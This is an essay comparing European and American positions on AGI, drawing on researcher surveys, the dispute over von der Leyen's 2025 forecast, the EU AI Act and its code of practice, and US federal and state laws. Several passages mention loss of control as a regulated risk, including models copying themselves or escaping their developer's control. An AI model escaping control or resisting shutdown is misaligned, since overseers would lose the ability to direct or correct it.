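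Schmidhuber disagrees with both Mensch and Hochreiter. He was born in Munich, spent most of his career in Switzerland, and now also works in Saudi Arabia. He says he has wanted since his teens to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. In 2017 he told *The Guardian* he expected machines to surpass people within about 30 years. He thinks such machines would spread into space, where most of the resources are, and take little interest in humans. He doesn't share Hinton's fear of that outcome, and argues that most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier.

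Two research networks founded in 2018 express a more collective European position. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, began with an open letter warning that Europe was losing its best machine learning researchers to North America. It supports top research groups and trains doctoral students in several countries. CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, covers all of AI, including symbolic reasoning and robotics. It has campaigned for AI with a "human-centred focus" and for a large shared research center modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

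Both networks were founded to support excellent research in Europe, keep scientists there and reduce dependence on foreign companies, not to build AGI. People can share these aims without believing that AGI is impossible or far away. Maksym Andriushchenko, who co-wrote the RAND Europe report, works at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen.

Doubts about AGI as a goal are common among researchers in general on both sides of the Atlantic. In the 2025 AAAI poll, 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. European caution alone can't account for this result, because Europeans made up 19% of all respondents. Even if every European who answered this question took that view, about 72% of the others must have taken it too, assuming the question drew the same mix of regions as the whole poll.

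In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers a different question, whether AGI is inevitable. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable). The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind.

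That survey could test for differences between European and American views better than any other. About 29% of the respondents who named a country worked in the European Union and 25% in the United States, or roughly 1,100 and 940 people. If these were random samples, they would be large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report that comparison. They did compare researchers in the United Kingdom, 11% of the sample, with the rest and found no substantial differences on any major issue. Overall, most respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and support for government funding of AI was much stronger for healthcare and education than for the military.

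### The dispute over von der Leyen's remark

In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the EU's executive, the European Commission, gave a much earlier date than most researchers do. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, according to the forum post *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI*.

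On 10 November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking the European Commission President to withdraw her statement about AI. The letter also asked her to examine companies' marketing claims carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). Its signatories included people from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later it had more than 200 signatures, according to Shrishak and Birhane (*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025).

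The signatories objected mainly to her sources. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the letter says the Commission had relied on remarks by Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei. The Czech blog post *ai a velka ocekavani 4* (2025) quotes the letter as calling these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". Even taken at face value, the three men's public statements supported her to differing degrees. Anthropic did expect powerful AI by early 2027, but Huang had allowed until 2029, and Altman's January 2025 claim about AGI gave no date.

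Von der Leyen's "next year" is almost over, and nobody can say for certain whether she was right, because there is no agreed test for "approach human reasoning". Her defenders could point to AI that completes software tasks lasting 16 hours, or to the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Her critics could answer that the same systems still fail some tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours. The letter's complaint about evidence doesn't depend on the outcome, because a forecast based on sales talk can still come true. But the results of 2026 make it harder to dismiss such early dates as mere marketing.

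The dispute was as much about priorities as about dates. According to the letter, citizens already face discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harm from AI. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher in Dublin, argue that talk of AGI and superintelligence leads the Commission to base policy on speculation and the views of American executives. Gebru and Bender make much the same argument in the United States.

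A month after the letter, Negele and colleagues asked von der Leyen to do more about AGI. They want her to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the authority of the report on Europe's economic competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Because AGI may be near, they want the report finished within six months. They also want it presented to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet.

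These two demands conflict less than they seem. The letter's signatories wanted the Commission to consult independent science, and Negele and colleagues want their proposed report to use the best available evidence and be explicit about uncertainty. A competent report would probably have treated "next year" as possible but not as its central forecast. The main disagreement is over whether AGI deserves a special effort at the highest level of government when the EU has not yet dealt with the harms people already suffer.

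The main reason Negele and colleagues give for urgency is Europe's weak position in the AI industry. According to RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI*, Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and European models are 6 to 12 months behind the best. Negele and colleagues fear that the EU will have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic weight.

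How much a delay of 6 to 12 months matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the delay also applies to METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If that length doubles every seven months, as it did at first, European models could handle tasks between about a half and a third as long as the best American ones. If it doubles every three months, as it has since 2024, the fraction falls to between a quarter and a sixteenth. The same delay would therefore leave Europe much further behind during the rapid acceleration that some American forecasters expect.

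### What official texts put first

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and doesn't mention AGI. Its stated purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. It bans some uses, such as scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It classes others as high-risk, including software that selects job applicants or decides who gets credit. Public bodies and some companies must assess how such a system could affect people's rights before using it.

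A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that might lead to AGI. The law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's introduction gives examples of these risks, including biological weapons, models that copy themselves, loss of control, discrimination and disinformation.

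The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the final version doesn't. The EU's list of dangers for the most powerful models is therefore closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than to those of Shrishak and Birhane. However, developers must still consider effects on fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

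OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Mistral therefore agreed to assess the danger of losing control of its models, even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, doesn't believe in AGI. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Since then the EU has postponed much of the part that protects people from harm by ordinary AI systems. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. So as 2026 ends, a company releasing one of the most powerful models in Europe must already assess the risk of losing control of it, while a company selling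 software that screens job applicants doesn't yet have to meet most of its duties.

US federal policy puts competition first. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race to win, and its main aims are faster innovation and more data centers. But it also calls for research on controlling and interpreting AI systems, and for testing the strongest models for national security risks.

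The White House changed its tone after the incidents of summer 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The US government now names superintelligence in an official document, while the EU's AI Act doesn't mention it but imposes legally binding duties.

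American states have gone further than the federal government.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main concern | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Health, safety and fundamental rights | An example of systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since July 2025 | Four systemic risks | One of the four |
| White House accord | Voluntary, since September 2026 | Companies' own controls and audits | No binding duty |
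| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Part of the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Severe harm from frontier models | Similar to California |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since January 2026 | Discrimination by employers' AI | None |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model escaping its developer's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Developers there had to register from November 2026, according to WXXI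 News.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has addressed a present harm by prohibiting employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, whether or not they intend to. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. These rules took effect almost two years before the EU's postponed rules on hiring software will apply, although people associate this kind of protection with Europe.

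There is no single American position. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California and the EU now agree fairly closely about which dangers the strongest models pose, and both disagree with the federal government about whether the law should make developers address them.

The United Kingdom fits neither the European nor the American pattern. In November 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where the United States, the EU and China signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. It also founded an AI Safety Institute, which tests leading American models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That month the United Kingdom and the United States both declined to sign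 the Paris summit's declaration. Four months later, the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its institute.

RAND puts the British institute's funding at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46 million. The AI Office is the Commission department that oversees the strongest models under the AI Act. At about €1.15 to the pound, the institute has about two and a half times as much money, although the UK has less than a sixth of the EU's population. The AI Office can demand information from developers and help the Commission to fine them, whereas the institute depends largely on companies' cooperation. The British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

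### Who counts as European

AGI as a research goal is partly a European idea. Shane Legg, who helped to popularize the term, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber was a director. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis still works in London, and in October 2026 he forecast that AGI was two to three years away. He and Legg both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, as did Altman and Amodei. If experts were grouped by place of work, the leaders of one of the most ambitious AGI projects would count as European, although an American company owns it.

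The American laboratories also rely on people who trained in Europe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, studied in Warsaw. Jack Clark of Anthropic is British, as is Stuart Russell, who took his first degree at Oxford before moving to California. LeCun, who studied in Paris, and Chollet are both French and made their careers at American companies. Hinton studied at Cambridge and Edinburgh, then spent most of his career in Canada. These people don't share a European position. Russell and LeCun, for example, hold opposite views on the danger of losing control of AI.

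The criticism that Europeans level at AGI is just as common in the United States, where Gebru, Bender, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all made their careers. North Americans have influenced European rules. Bengio, who works in Montreal, helped lead the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter. The RAND Europe report also has co-authors at Stanford and MIT.

Laws are poor evidence of what researchers in a region think, because they also reflect industry lobbying, voters and existing legal traditions. The EU already had a charter of fundamental rights and strict data protection law when it wrote the AI Act, so its officials had a framework for regulating AI as a threat to rights. The US government had a long rivalry with China over technology. Neither government polled AI researchers before choosing its approach.

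Surveys that allow a comparison of priorities show much less contrast than the laws do. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% among both researchers educated in Europe and those educated in North America. It was 10% among those educated in Asia.
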